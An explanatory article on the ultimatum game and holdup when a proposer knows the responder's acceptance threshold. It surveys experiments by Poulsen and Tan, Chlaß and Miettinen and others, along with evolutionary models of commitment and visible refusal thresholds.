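# Ultimatum bargaining and holdup when one party knows the other's acceptance threshold

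## The ultimatum game, acceptance thresholds and holdup

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a way to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses it. Each receives the proposed share if the responder accepts, and both get nothing otherwise. There are no counter-offers or further rounds. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) reported the first experiment with the game in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, and economists and psychologists have since published thousands more.

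The ultimatum game is a simple model of any take-it-or-leave-it offer, such as a price tag or a final wage offer. Usually the proposer has to guess how little the responder will accept. But a company with detailed records on each customer comes close to knowing, and so might a negotiating program that can inspect the program it is bargaining with. A predictor is a party that can work out the other's lowest acceptable offer before making its own. A predictor sometimes takes nearly everything, but the result depends on exactly what it knows and on why the responder's minimum is where it is.

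### Equilibria of the game

Suppose two sides have $10 to divide. The proposer offers y dollars and keeps 10 − y. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, write the responder's decision as δ, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal, so the proposer receives δ(10 − y) and the responder receives δy. Because the responder moves second, the responder's strategy is a rule for answering every possible offer. The simplest rule is to accept m dollars or more and refuse anything less, where m is the responder's acceptance threshold.

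A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer y, because rejecting it pays zero, and is indifferent when y is zero. A proposer who expects this offers a cent or nothing and keeps nearly all of the $10.

"Refuse less than $5" can still be part of a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only their own strategy. Suppose the responder follows that rule and the proposer offers $5. A higher offer would leave the proposer with less than $5, and a lower one would leave the proposer with nothing. The responder gets $5, and no other rule would get more from this offer. The same reasoning applies to $1, $7, $9 or any other threshold when the proposer offers exactly that amount, so every division of the money is a possible equilibrium outcome.

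These equilibria depend on a threat of refusal that the responder never has to carry out. Subgame perfection, a stricter condition that the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, requires each player's strategy to be a best reply from every point of the game onward, including points that the players never reach. If the proposer offers $3, the responder must choose between $3 and nothing, and a responder who cares only about money does better by accepting. The rule "refuse less than $5" therefore violates subgame perfection, as does any rule that requires refusing a positive offer. Only thresholds of zero and one cent satisfy the condition, so the proposer keeps $10 or $9.99.

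### What people offer and refuse

People do not play as theory predicts. Falk's lecture slides, *Bargaining experiments*, give the results of the 1982 study, in which pairs of inexperienced subjects divided sums of 4 to 10 German marks. The mean offer was 37%, and 7 of the 21 proposers offered an equal split. A week later, with experienced subjects, the mean offer fell to 32% and only two proposers offered half. These offers were closer to the theoretical prediction, but responders refused 5 of the 21.

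Larger collections of data give similar averages. In *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40.4% and a mean refusal rate of 16.2%. On a $10 pie, the average offer would be about $4, and about one responder in six would refuse. The share offered fell by less than 6 percentage points between the smallest pie in the collection and the largest, which was worth 17.6% of a year's GDP per head. Refusals also became rarer as the stakes rose.

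Averages hide how sharply the refusal rate rises as the offer falls. In the usual pattern, according to Güth and Kocher, responders almost always accept offers of 40–50% of the pie, and acceptance rates quickly approach zero below 20%. Some groups don't fit this pattern so neatly. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students*, a section of an economics textbook, gives results for Kenyan farmers and American students, which the table below scales to a $10 pie. The proposer's expected payoff is the amount kept multiplied by the chance of acceptance.

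| Offer | Farmers who refuse | Proposer's expected payoff | Students who refuse | Proposer's expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 100% | $0 | 100% | $0 |
| $1 | 100% | $0 | 40% | $5.40 |
| $2 | 90% | $0.80 | 35% | $5.20 |
| $3 | 48% | $3.64 | 15% | $5.95 |
| $4 | 4% | $5.76 | 10% | $5.40 |
| $5 | 0% | $5.00 | 0% | $5.00 |

A purely selfish proposer should offer $4 to a farmer and $3 to a student. Those were the most common offers in the two groups, so a large offer isn't necessarily generous.

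Other games help to separate generosity from fear of refusal. In the dictator game, the proposer divides the money and the other side has no say. Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues (2021), in *Social preferences across different populations*, compared 96 ultimatum results with 144 dictator results and found mean offers of 41.5% and 25.3%, respectively. Fear of refusal seems to account for a good part of the difference, at least in richer countries; in the least developed ones, the gap was not statistically significant. The impunity game is a sharper test because a responder who refuses loses only their own share, while the proposer keeps theirs. Falk reports that in Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick's 1995 experiment with this game, every offer in the last five rounds was the selfish one.

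### Why responders refuse

The best-known account is inequity aversion, the dislike of unequal outcomes, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt formalized in 1999. A responder who is offered y dollars out of $10, where y is less than 5, gets a utility of y − α(10 − 2y) from accepting. Here 10 − 2y is the gap between the two shares, and α measures how much the responder minds being behind. Refusal leaves both sides with nothing and gives the responder a utility of zero, so the responder accepts when y is at least 10α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is $2.50 when α = 0.5 and $4 when α = 2, and it stays below $5 however large α is, which matches the finding that almost everybody accepts an equal split.

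Rival explanations appeal to anger, frustrated expectations, or reciprocity, the wish to answer unkind treatment in kind. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, tried to explain several of the findings with one model by adding a moral motive to the formula. In their model, a moral person imagines that the other side follows the same strategy, and puts weight κ on that imagined case and 1 − κ on the actual money. If people value every dollar equally, the threshold becomes 10α/(1 − κ + 2α), provided that the responder would offer at least that much in the proposer's place. With α = 0.5 again, raising κ from 0 to 0.4 lifts the threshold from $2.50 to about $3.13. But if α is zero, the threshold is zero for any κ below 1. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe conclude that spite drives refusals and that morality amplifies it.

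The conclusion is closer to the older account than it sounds, because "spite" in this model is the same α, the dislike of being behind. The amplification also follows from a modelling choice, because a higher κ reduces the weight on the actual money but not on the dislike of being behind. The predictions about who refuses are more informative. Using estimates from an earlier laboratory study, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe predict positive thresholds both for people who give nothing in the dictator game and for people who give a lot, and earlier experimenters had observed both kinds of refuser. However, the predicted thresholds were lower than the observed ones, and the two economists treat the exercise as mainly qualitative.

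Mistakes may explain some refusals, but not all of them. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) points out that a responder who turns down 1 euro out of 10 loses 1 euro, while a proposer whose offer of 2 euros would have been accepted loses 8. Because refusing a low offer costs the responder so little, selfish players might keep making this mistake for a long time. But if mistakes were the only cause of refusals, the most common threshold should be zero and higher thresholds should be steadily rarer, and laboratory data do not fit that pattern.

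In an experiment that CORE Econ describes, some proposers faced two responders, either of whom could take the deal. Responders refused less often when they had a competitor, and the average accepted offer fell from 43% of the pie to 26%. One responder's refusal might not deprive the proposer of anything, since the other might accept. Many people apparently refuse in order to affect what the proposer gets, and accept lower offers when refusing may not do that.

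### Reservation point and acceptance threshold

In the plain game, a responder without a deal gets nothing. Suppose the responder instead has an alternative worth $2, such as a payment from the experimenter if the bargain fails. The responder's reservation point is then $2, the offer at which a deal leaves the responder exactly as well off as no deal. Alternatives determine the reservation point, while the acceptance threshold is a policy, the lowest offer the responder will take. The two are equal for a responder who cares only about money and has made no binding promises. They differ for most people in the experiments. For example, a student who turns down $2 with nothing to fall back on has a reservation point of zero and a threshold above $2.

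The surplus is how much more the two sides get in total with a deal than without one. If they are dividing $10, and without a deal the responder would get $2 and the proposer would get nothing, the surplus is $8.

If the proposer knows about the $2 alternative and the responder has no policy beyond taking the better option, the proposer offers $2 (or a cent more, to break the tie), the responder accepts, and the proposer gets the whole surplus. This responder would do better if the proposer were unsure of the alternative. If the proposer thought it equally likely to be $2 or $4, an offer of $2 would be accepted half the time and earn the proposer $4 on average, while an offer of $4 would always be accepted and earn $6. The proposer would therefore offer $4, giving the responder $2 more than the reservation point.

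A known threshold can have the opposite effect. If a responder with the same $2 alternative will refuse anything under $7, and the proposer knows this, the proposer can keep $3 by offering $7 or get nothing by offering less. The proposer therefore offers $7, and the responder gets $5 of the $8 surplus. Both would be worse off if the proposer knew only about the $2 alternative, because the proposer would offer $2 and be refused, leaving the proposer with nothing and the responder with $2.

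The student figures in the table show both effects. Suppose that each student has a fixed threshold and that proposers, who would otherwise offer everyone $3, can see it. The 60% of students who would accept $1 now get $1 instead of $3. The 15% who would have refused $3 now get $4 or $5 instead of nothing, so no deal fails. The proposers' average payoff rises from $5.95 to $8.00 and the responders' average falls from $2.55 to $2.00. Prediction therefore hurts responders as a group but helps those who would have refused $3. The calculation makes the large assumption that responders don't change their thresholds when they learn that proposers can see them. In one later experiment, proposers could look up the responder's minimum.

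### Information rent, commitment and holdup

An information rent is the surplus a party keeps because the other side does not know its reservation point. The extra $2 in the example above is an information rent because it exists only while the proposer is unsure whether the responder's alternative is worth $2 or $4. If the proposer learns which it is, the responder loses the rent, even though the responder's circumstances have not changed.

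A commitment binds someone in advance to do something they would not want to do when the time comes. The responder who refuses anything under $7 needs a commitment, or something that works like one. If the offer is $6 and the alternative is $2, refusing costs $4, so a responder who cares only about money would rather accept. A proposer who foresees this will not believe the threat. The responder could sign a contract that penalizes accepting less than $7, or send an agent with strict orders. A well-known temper might also work. Akdeniz and van Veelen describe how a disposition to refuse low offers can gain a responder more than it loses in this way, provided proposers can find out the lowest offer the responder will accept.

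Holdup occurs when one party takes the gains from another's investment by setting terms after the investment's cost can no longer be recovered. For example, a baker builds $50,000 worth of ovens into a rented shop, and the landlord then raises the rent. The baker's reservation point no longer includes the $50,000, because that money is gone whether the baker stays or leaves. A landlord who knows the baker's figures and makes a single offer can therefore charge for the value of the ovens as well as the shop. A baker who foresees this may never build the ovens, in which case the surplus is never created, a greater loss than if it were divided badly.

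Three questions decide how bargains of this kind turn out:

- **What does the proposer know?** It may know only how a whole population tends to respond, or it may know this responder's reservation point, or the acceptance threshold itself. Knowing the reservation point is not enough to predict a responder whose threshold lies above it.
- **Can the responder choose its threshold?** Anger or a dislike of being behind gives a person a threshold that they never picked and perhaps cannot move. A responder free to pick any threshold, and sure that a money-minded proposer will see it, would ask for nearly all of the $10.
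- **Who commits first?** A responder who visibly binds itself to refuse less than $7 leaves the proposer to choose between $3 and nothing, which is the kind of move that the economist Thomas Schelling made central to the study of bargaining. But if the proposer has already bound itself to offer $3 and no more, the same commitment by the responder only destroys the deal.

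## An experiment in which proposers could look up the responder's minimum

Free information never hurts a person who is deciding alone, because they can ignore it. It might hurt a proposer in bargaining, because a responder who learns that the proposer can see their acceptance threshold may choose a different one. Poulsen and Tan (2007), in *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game*, tested whether this could leave the proposer worse off than if the information were unavailable.

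In Poulsen and Tan's experiment, the responder stated a minimum acceptable offer while the proposer simultaneously decided whether to learn that minimum for free. The proposer then made an offer. If it met the minimum, it went through, and if it was lower, both sides got nothing. The responder could not reconsider, so the minimum was a real commitment. In a comparison treatment, proposers could not learn the minimum. Subjects played repeatedly, so Poulsen and Tan could also see whether behavior changed with experience.

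### Why looking should backfire

If both sides care only about money, a proposer who has looked and seen a minimum of m dollars offers exactly m of the $10 pie and keeps 10 − m, as long as m is less than $10.

Looking up the responder's minimum, m, is never worse for the proposer than guessing an offer, y, and is usually better, whatever the minimum is. If y is above m, looking would have saved the proposer y − m. If y is below m, looking would have secured a deal worth 10 − m to the proposer. If y equals m, looking makes no difference. Looking also cannot raise the minimum, because the responder chooses it without knowing whether the proposer will look.

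A responder who expects the proposer to look and to pay any minimum below $10 sets a minimum of $9.99, which leaves the proposer one cent. In the comparison treatment, as in the plain game, the proposer keeps $9.99. Having the option to look, even at no charge, therefore lowers the proposer's payoff by $9.98.

Being able to look hurts proposers because responders expect them to do it. A proposer would like to promise not to look, but the responder cannot check, and the proposer would still have every reason to look if the responder believed the promise. Similarly, in the evolutionary model in *Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game* (Poulsen, 2007), responders get more of the surplus as correct information about thresholds becomes more likely and less costly.

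The prediction is a little less secure than the derivation suggests, because there is another Nash equilibrium, in which every responder asks for exactly $5 and every proposer offers $5 without looking up the minimum. That equilibrium is fragile, since a proposer who doesn't look loses money once some responders ask for $3 and others for $6.

The information could also hurt proposers even if responders set minimums well below $9.99. A proposer who always looks up the minimum and offers exactly that earns $10 minus the average minimum. Against the American students in the earlier table, a proposer could earn at most $5.95 by guessing, so the information would start to hurt proposers once the students' average minimum rose from $2 to more than $4.05.

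### What proposers and responders did

According to the summary in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011), responders set higher minimums when proposers could look them up than in the comparison treatment, as predicted. As the rounds passed, more proposers looked, and more of them used the information to maximize their earnings. But about a third stayed uninformed and offered half.

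Most of the proposers who looked matched the responder's minimum, as the theory predicts, only when it was half of the pie or less. In terms of the $10 pie, such a proposer would give $2 to a responder who asked for $2 and keep $8, but would give up $3 rather than pay a responder who asked for $7. In the working-paper version, Poulsen and Tan (2004) call this a self-servingly fair use of the information.

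Inequity aversion explains part of this behavior. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a proposer who meets a minimum m above $5 gets a utility of (10 − m) − α(2m − 10), so the proposer pays as long as m is no more than 10(1 + α)/(1 + 2α). That ceiling is $7.50 when α = 0.5 and $6 when α = 2. It stays above $5 however large α is, so the model predicts that proposers will pay somewhat more than half when they have to. Unless most of the responders who wanted more than half wanted much more, something else probably influenced the proposers too, such as a rule of thumb about equal shares or a wish to punish greed.

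Whatever the motive, the refusals made high demands less profitable than asking for half. If a third of proposers offer half without looking up the minimum, and most of the rest won't go above half, then fewer than a third of all proposers will pay a responder who asks for $9, so that demand earns less than $3 on average. A responder who asks for $5 gets $5 from everyone. Even a responder who cares only about money should therefore ask for about half, unless more than half of all proposers are willing to pay any price. Proposers moved toward the theory's prediction over the rounds, but still far too few would accept a demand of $9.99 to make it more profitable than asking for half.

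Being able to look up the responder's minimum lowered proposers' average payoff slightly and raised responders', as the theory predicts, but both changes were smaller than predicted. This may be because a proposer who turns down $3 loses money in that round, while other proposers benefit if responders learn to ask for less.

The theory is more clearly wrong about efficiency. Poulsen and Tan found that the option to look increased inefficiency, meaning that more pairs ended with nothing. Looking should have eliminated refusals, because an informed proposer who always matches the minimum never loses a deal. But responders raised their minimums, and some proposers offered less, either because they had not looked or because they were unwilling to match the minimum they saw.

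### When the proposer sees the minimum automatically

It is hard to tell from this experiment how much the result depends on proposers who declined to look. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) removed that choice in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*. In Jena, 288 students played 16 rounds, each with a different partner, to divide €12. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing, so the surplus was €10. In the ordinary ultimatum treatment, the responder's minimum stayed hidden. In another treatment, the computer showed it to the proposer before the offer, and the responder could not go back on it, as if a contract or a delegate with strict orders had fixed it.

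Theory gives the responder €10 in that treatment. No responder asked for €10. Most asked for about €6, half of the pie.

Visible minimums still helped responders. Chlaß and Miettinen estimate that by the last round, the responder earned about €5.90 on average when the minimum was visible and €3.60 when it was hidden. The proposer earned between €5.70 and €5.90 in both cases, with no significant difference. Agreement was 21 percentage points more likely with visible minimums, so the responders' gain came almost entirely from deals that would otherwise have failed. Poulsen and Tan found the opposite effect on efficiency. The two designs differ in several ways, but one likely reason is that when the minimum was visible, no proposer in Jena could make an offer without knowing it.

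Responders in Jena also pressed their advantage less than proposers did. A responder who sets a visible minimum is in nearly the same strategic position as a proposer in the ordinary game, because each makes a demand that the other can only meet or refuse. Yet proposers in the ordinary game asked for clearly more than half, and their demands grew over the rounds. Chlaß and Miettinen argue that a dislike of unequal outcomes can't explain the difference by itself, since it should restrain both sides equally. They favor explanations in which people care about the options that others leave them. A minimum of €8 prevents the proposer from dividing the money equally, and the proposer may retaliate by letting the deal fail, as informed proposers mostly did in Poulsen and Tan's experiment.

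### Refusing to look where the other side can see it

Schelling argued that ignorance can strengthen a bargainer if the other side knows about it. In Poulsen and Tan's experiment, proposers who refused to look up the responder's minimum could not benefit this way, because responders chose their minimums without knowing who would look. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves*, designed an experiment in which the refusal could be public.

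Two players divided 100 points, worth about $3.60. Player B first chose whether to see player A's demand. A then named a demand, and B named one after that. If the demands added up to 100 or less, each player got what they had demanded. Otherwise, both got nothing. Seeing the demand puts B in the same position as a proposer who has looked up the minimum, because B can take what is left or leave both players with nothing. A can exploit this by demanding 99. That demand is risky if A knows that B will not see it, since B may well ask for 50.

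There were 254 subjects in Copenhagen, spread over four versions of the game, and each played 15 rounds. In one version, A learned B's decision before making a demand. Fewer than 40% of B players refused to look at the start, and more than 85% did so by the end. The refusals paid off:

| Version of the game | B's decision | A's average demand | B's average earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A learns B's decision | Refuses to look | 49.6 | 46.3 |
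| A learns B's decision | Looks | 63.3 | 31.2 |
| A doesn't learn it | Refuses to look | 59.9 | 21.4 |
| A doesn't learn it | Looks | 59.9 | 33.7 |

A secret refusal only deprives B of useful information. B players seem to have understood this from early on, refusing only 18% of the time when A would not find out, but they took much longer to learn to refuse in public. Player A earned about 46 points whether or not B publicly refused, because B players who saw a large demand often wrecked the deal.

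In theory, B isn't guaranteed half, because once A knows that B won't look, any two demands that add up to 100 are an equilibrium, including 90 for A and 10 for B. Poulsen and Roos assumed that players would settle on the equal split because it stands out, and about 90% of A players' demands in that situation were exactly 50. Where no division stands out so clearly, a public refusal to look could be much riskier.

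### Facts the responder cannot choose

The argument that free information backfires holds only if the responder can raise the minimum that the proposer is about to see. A responder's outside alternative, such as another job offer or another buyer, usually doesn't improve just because the proposer has found out about it.

In the earlier example, the responder's alternative is equally likely to be worth $2 or $4. An uninformed proposer offers $4 and earns $6. An informed proposer offers exactly what the alternative is worth and earns $8 or $6, an average of $7. The information gains the proposer $1 on average and costs the responder the same amount, because it removes the responder's information rent. If the alternative is instead equally likely to be worth $2 or $7, an uninformed proposer offers $2, which fails half the time and earns $4 on average. An informed proposer earns $8 or $3, an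 average of $5.50, and the responder is no worse off. The extra $1.50 comes from deals that would have failed without the information. The information doesn't hurt the proposer in either case, as long as responders accept any offer that matches their alternative.

Gehrig, Levínský and Güth (2016), in *On the Value of Transparency and Information Acquisition in Bargaining*, put proposers in this position and let them buy information about the responder's unknown alternative. Proposers bought too much of it in every version of the experiment. One possible reason is that they mistook the value of the alternative for the responder's acceptance threshold. A responder with a $2 alternative who dislikes getting less than the proposer (α = 0.5), but doesn't mind getting more, refuses anything under $3.50, so a proposer who buys the information and offers $2 is still rejected.

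Responders in that experiment accepted more often when they could see whether the proposer had bought the information. Gehrig and colleagues found that this visibility also made the information more valuable, both to the individual buyer and to the two sides together. Responders may have forgiven low offers from proposers who had to guess, since those offers are less insulting, but forgiveness alone would have made ignorance more valuable. Informed offers must therefore have benefited from visibility as well.

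Conrads and Irlenbusch's own experiment, with 592 people in Cologne, supports forgiveness more clearly. The proposer chose between two fixed offers, A and B. A coin toss, whose result the responder always knew, determined what the offers were worth to the responder. If the toss came out one way, A paid €6 to the proposer and €1 to the responder, while B paid the proposer slightly less than €6 and the responder a nearly equal amount. If it came out the other way, A was better for both. A proposer who didn't know the result could choose A in the hope that it suited both of them. The table shows how many responders were willing to take the €1. Each responder answered for both offers, so the counts include people who did not receive offer A.

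| What the responder knew about the proposer | Accepted €1 against €6 |
| --- | --- |
| Could not have known the result | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Knew the result without asking | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Chose to find out | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| Chose not to find out | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Didn't know, but may have tried to find out | 21 of 31 (68%) |

Responders readily excused a low offer when the proposer had no way to learn their minimum, and were less forgiving when the proposer had chosen not to look. The evidence that choosing not to look helped proposers at all is thin, because the difference in acceptance rates, 58% against 40% for proposers who looked, could easily be chance with groups this small. A comparison within the same people is more convincing. Of the 35 responders whose proposer had looked, 14 accepted the €1, and 21 said they would have accepted it from a proposer who had chosen not to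 look. The second answer was hypothetical, but the shift was statistically significant.

Fairness can also weaken when responders know less. Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023) varied how much bargainers knew in a game that includes the ultimatum game as a special case. As they removed information, offers became less generous and responders accepted unfair offers more often.

The proposers who avoided information in Cologne seem to have been quite different from those in Poulsen and Tan's experiment. In Cologne, 12 of the 23 proposers who chose not to find out said they would have made the €6 and €1 offer even if they had known what it meant, while only 3 of the 35 who did find out made it. Poulsen and Tan's uninformed proposers offered half. The difference makes sense because staying ignorant in Cologne let proposers avoid learning that a profitable offer would hurt someone, whereas in Poulsen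 and Tan's game it meant giving up the chance to find out how little the responder would take.

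## Populations in which other players can see who rejects low offers

A responder who rejects a $3 offer in a one-round game gives up $3 and gets nothing in return. Many people reject such offers anyway, so something must keep the habit from dying out. Evolutionary game theorists look for the reason by modeling populations over many generations. Each player has a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common because people inherit them or copy them from successful neighbors.

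In the plain game, where players can't see each other's past rejections, the habit of rejecting low offers dies out. Page and Nowak (2001), in *A Generalized Adaptive Dynamics Framework can Describe the Evolutionary Ultimatum Game*, simulated 100 players who each had a fixed share they offered as proposer and a lowest share they accepted as responder. Every player played every other in both roles, left offspring in proportion to earnings, and passed on both values with small random changes. Thresholds fell because responders earned nothing from offers they refused. Offers then fell too, and both ended near zero. They stayed slightly positive because mutation kept producing a few higher thresholds, and proposers earned the most by offering enough for almost all responders to accept.

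### When accepting a low offer becomes known

*Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) models a population in which proposers sometimes learn what a responder has accepted before. It first examines a small game with two possible offers, such as $4 and $1 out of $10. "Reasonable" players offer $1 and accept anything. "Fair" players offer $4 and refuse $1. A third type, called soft here, offers $4 but would accept $1.

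When players can't see who rejects low offers, fair and soft players earn the same as long as everyone offers $4, because fair players have no reason to refuse. Whenever a few reasonable players appear, fair players lose $1 each time they refuse a $1 offer, and soft players gradually replace fair ones. Offering $1 earns $9 from a soft player and nothing from a fair one, while offering $4 always earns $6. Once more than two-thirds of the population is soft, low offers pay better and the reasonable strategy takes over.

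If players who usually offer $4 sometimes hear that a responder would take $1, their average offer to such responders might fall to $3.90. Soft players would then earn less than fair players wherever high offers are common, so the fair strategy would spread among soft players. Any reduction, however small, has this effect. Reasonable players can still win if they start out numerous enough. Against fair players alone, they need more than 61% of the population, or 70% if the reduction is a full dollar. Nowak and colleagues show that the fair strategy wins in the long run when random mutation is added.

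In one simulation, 100 players could make any offer. Each proposed and responded about 50 times per generation, and a fixed fraction of the population heard about each accepted deal. Proposers offered their usual amount or the lowest amount they knew the responder had taken, whichever was smaller. One time in ten, they tried a slightly lower offer to test whether the responder would accept it. When nobody heard about past deals, offers and thresholds ended near zero. As the fraction who heard grew, both approached half of the pie, even if no two players met twice, with thresholds a little below offers.

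*Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (2014) argues that reputation gives players who take both roles no reason to prefer high offers, because they get half of the money on average under any shared rule. This is true of the population as a whole. If everyone offers $1, each player earns $9 as proposer and $1 as responder, the same total as earning $5 twice. But this doesn't show that high offers cannot spread, because a strategy spreads by earning more than the strategies around it, and players known to accept low offers earn less than neighbors known to reject them.

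### How often proposers must see the threshold

Suppose a proposer has probability q of seeing the responder's threshold. A proposer who sees it offers exactly that amount, and one who doesn't offers $4, the going rate. A responder with a threshold of $9 gets $9 when the proposer sees it and nothing otherwise, an average of 9q dollars. A responder with a threshold of $4 always gets $4. The higher threshold therefore earns more on average when q is greater than 4/9, or about 44%.

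| Threshold | Average earnings if q = 0.2 | If q = 0.5 | If q = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 | $3.60 | $3.00 | $2.40 |
| $4 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| $6 | $1.20 | $3.00 | $4.80 |
| $9 | $1.80 | $4.50 | $7.20 |

Thresholds below $4 do worse than $4 in every column, because proposers who see them offer less. Even a slight chance of being seen therefore pushes thresholds up to the going rate of $4. Setting a threshold above $4 is much riskier, especially if it is only slightly higher. A threshold of $4.50, for example, does better than $4 only if q is above 8/9.

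If thresholds change only gradually, they can keep rising only if the usual offer rises too. The usual offer can rise because thresholds vary among responders, and a proposer who cannot see them has to offer more than the average threshold to avoid frequent refusals. When offers are higher, responders can have somewhat higher thresholds without losing too much from rejected offers. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that a modest advantage for responders with high thresholds can therefore eventually lead proposers to make sizable offers even to responders they know nothing about.

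### A model with fewer restrictions

Nowak and colleagues allowed only strategies in which the offer and the threshold added up to no more than the whole pie, so nobody could demand more as a responder than they kept as a proposer. They explain in a note that without this rule, perfect knowledge would lead proposers to offer almost everything, because the responder would in effect set the offer. The rule therefore helps keep the simulated population near an equal split. If offers are at least as high as thresholds, and the two add up to no more than $10, no threshold can exceed $5.

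Akdeniz and van Veelen drop the rule and replace the record of past deals with a fixed probability that the proposer knows the responder's threshold, whether from reputation, facial expression or anything else. Each player has three numbers: a threshold, an offer to make when they don't know the responder's threshold, and the highest threshold they will match when they do. An informed proposer may therefore exceed their usual offer or refuse to match the threshold, and selection determines which response becomes common.

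When the probability of seeing a threshold is zero, refusing an offer never brings a benefit. Positive thresholds survive only because refusing a small offer is a mistake that loses little, so selection is slow to remove it. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) had explained refusals in this way. Akdeniz and van Veelen could isolate what commitment adds by raising the probability above zero while holding everything else fixed.

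Mistakes that barely reduce a player's payoff raised offers and thresholds less than earlier models suggested. In the models of Gale and colleagues and of David Rand and colleagues (2013), a mutant's threshold was equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. The average mutant therefore demanded about half of the pie, and mutation itself pushed thresholds up. When Akdeniz and van Veelen made mutants differ only slightly from their parents, average offers and thresholds fell considerably.

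The average threshold rose again as proposers saw thresholds more often, because a visible threshold worked as a commitment. Proposers who could not see the threshold also offered more, since the responders they faced might still refuse. When proposers always saw the threshold, the roles in the original game reversed: responders demanded nearly everything, and proposers gave it to them.

### Comparison with laboratory thresholds

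Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled eight experiments in which responders stated in advance what they would accept. Fewer thresholds were below 25% of the pie than between 25% and 50%, whereas the reverse would be true if responders were only making mistakes that cost them little. Akdeniz and van Veelen also pooled experiments in which responders answered actual offers. A selfish but error-prone responder should accept an offer of nothing half the time and any positive offer more often than not, but real responders rejected very low offers more often than they accepted them. Practice does not seem to correct the supposed mistake either. *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (2018) cites a review of repeated experiments in which responders became less willing to accept low offers as they gained experience.

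This is better evidence against explaining rejections as mistakes than for explaining them as commitment. Akdeniz and van Veelen can produce average thresholds from near zero to nearly the whole pie by varying how often proposers see thresholds, so their model can fit almost any laboratory average, such as the 37.4% that *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game* (2014) reports. They make a similar complaint about the 2013 model, in which weakening selection can produce any average up to half. The published version of their paper therefore concludes only that the data do not rule out commitment.

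Two findings they cite support the commitment explanation more directly. Refusal rates depend on whether a person or a computer made the proposal, and on what else the proposer could have offered. Neither factor should matter to a responder who simply dislikes unequal outcomes, but these effects make sense if people refuse in order to influence those who choose the offers.

Private refusals are harder to explain. Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, point out that people punish unfairness even in anonymous, one-time encounters with strangers, and argue that theories based on signaling or reputation do not explain this satisfactorily. In Nowak and colleagues' model, a responder who refused low offers in public but took them in private would earn more than one who always refused them. The model therefore explains private refusals only if people can't easily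 adjust their behavior to the audience. That is more plausible if others judge them by their temperament rather than by their past deals.

### Why information hurts proposers as a group

In Poulsen's 2007 model, proposers' rules for using any information they get about responders' acceptance thresholds evolve along with the thresholds. Reliable, cheap information benefits any one proposer, but in the long run it raises responders' share and hurts proposers as a group.

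Seeing responders' thresholds can help an individual proposer but leave proposers worse off once responders adapt. Suppose the two are dividing $10, and half of responders demand $9 while the other half would take $4. A proposer who can't tell them apart does best by offering $4, which earns $3 on average. A proposer who can tell earns $6 from half of them and $1 from the rest, an average of $3.50, so the information is worth 50 cents. But if q, the share of encounters in which the proposer is informed, exceeds 4/9, responders who demand $9 earn more than those who would take $4, and the higher threshold spreads. Once nearly everyone demands $9, proposers earn $1 whether they are informed or not, compared with $6 when everyone would take $4.

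A proposer who gives up the information to prevent this loses 50 cents and barely changes q, which depends on all proposers. A high price for the information would protect proposers better. If looking cost 60 cents in the half-and-half population, no proposer would look, and a responder with a threshold of $9 would earn nothing.

### Tastes that evolve

Most people decide whether to refuse an offer without a set number in mind. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari used the indirect evolutionary approach in 1992 to explain reciprocal behavior. In this approach, players inherit preferences and act rationally on them, and the money they earn determines which preferences spread. The dislike of being behind, α in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, could be such a preference. If proposers can see α, responders with a higher α get higher offers and earn more, so α keeps growing and offers approach $5, the formula's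 upper limit on thresholds. Such preferences would lead toward an equal split without a rule against demanding more, but they would not explain why people mind getting less than half rather than less than 90%.

Huck and Oechssler (1998) prove in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Fair Allocations* that a preference for punishing unfair offers succeeds in small groups even if proposers cannot see who has it, and that it nearly always leads to equal splits. One possible advantage of refusing in a small group is that it lowers a rival's payoff. When $10 is being divided, refusing an offer of y dollars costs the responder y and the proposer 10 − y. The average loss among the other N − 1 members of the group is then (10 − y)/(N − 1), which is greater than y only if y is less than 10/N. This could justify refusing offers below $2 in a group of five, but only those below 10 cents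 in a group of 100.

Visibility matters much more in larger populations. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (Poulsen, 2003) shows that selection eliminates tough responders from the ultimatum game when proposers do not directly observe their commitment to refuse low offers.

Proposers might also do without information about individuals by assuming that others are like themselves. Page and Nowak studied players who always offered the smallest amount they would accept. If that amount is m dollars for everyone else, a player with a slightly higher amount has every offer accepted, refuses everyone else's, and earns about 10 − m dollars. A player with a slightly lower amount has every offer refused, accepts everyone else's, and earns about m dollars. Players with the higher amount earn more until m reaches about $5, where the population settles.

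### Bluffing, stubbornness and lost deals

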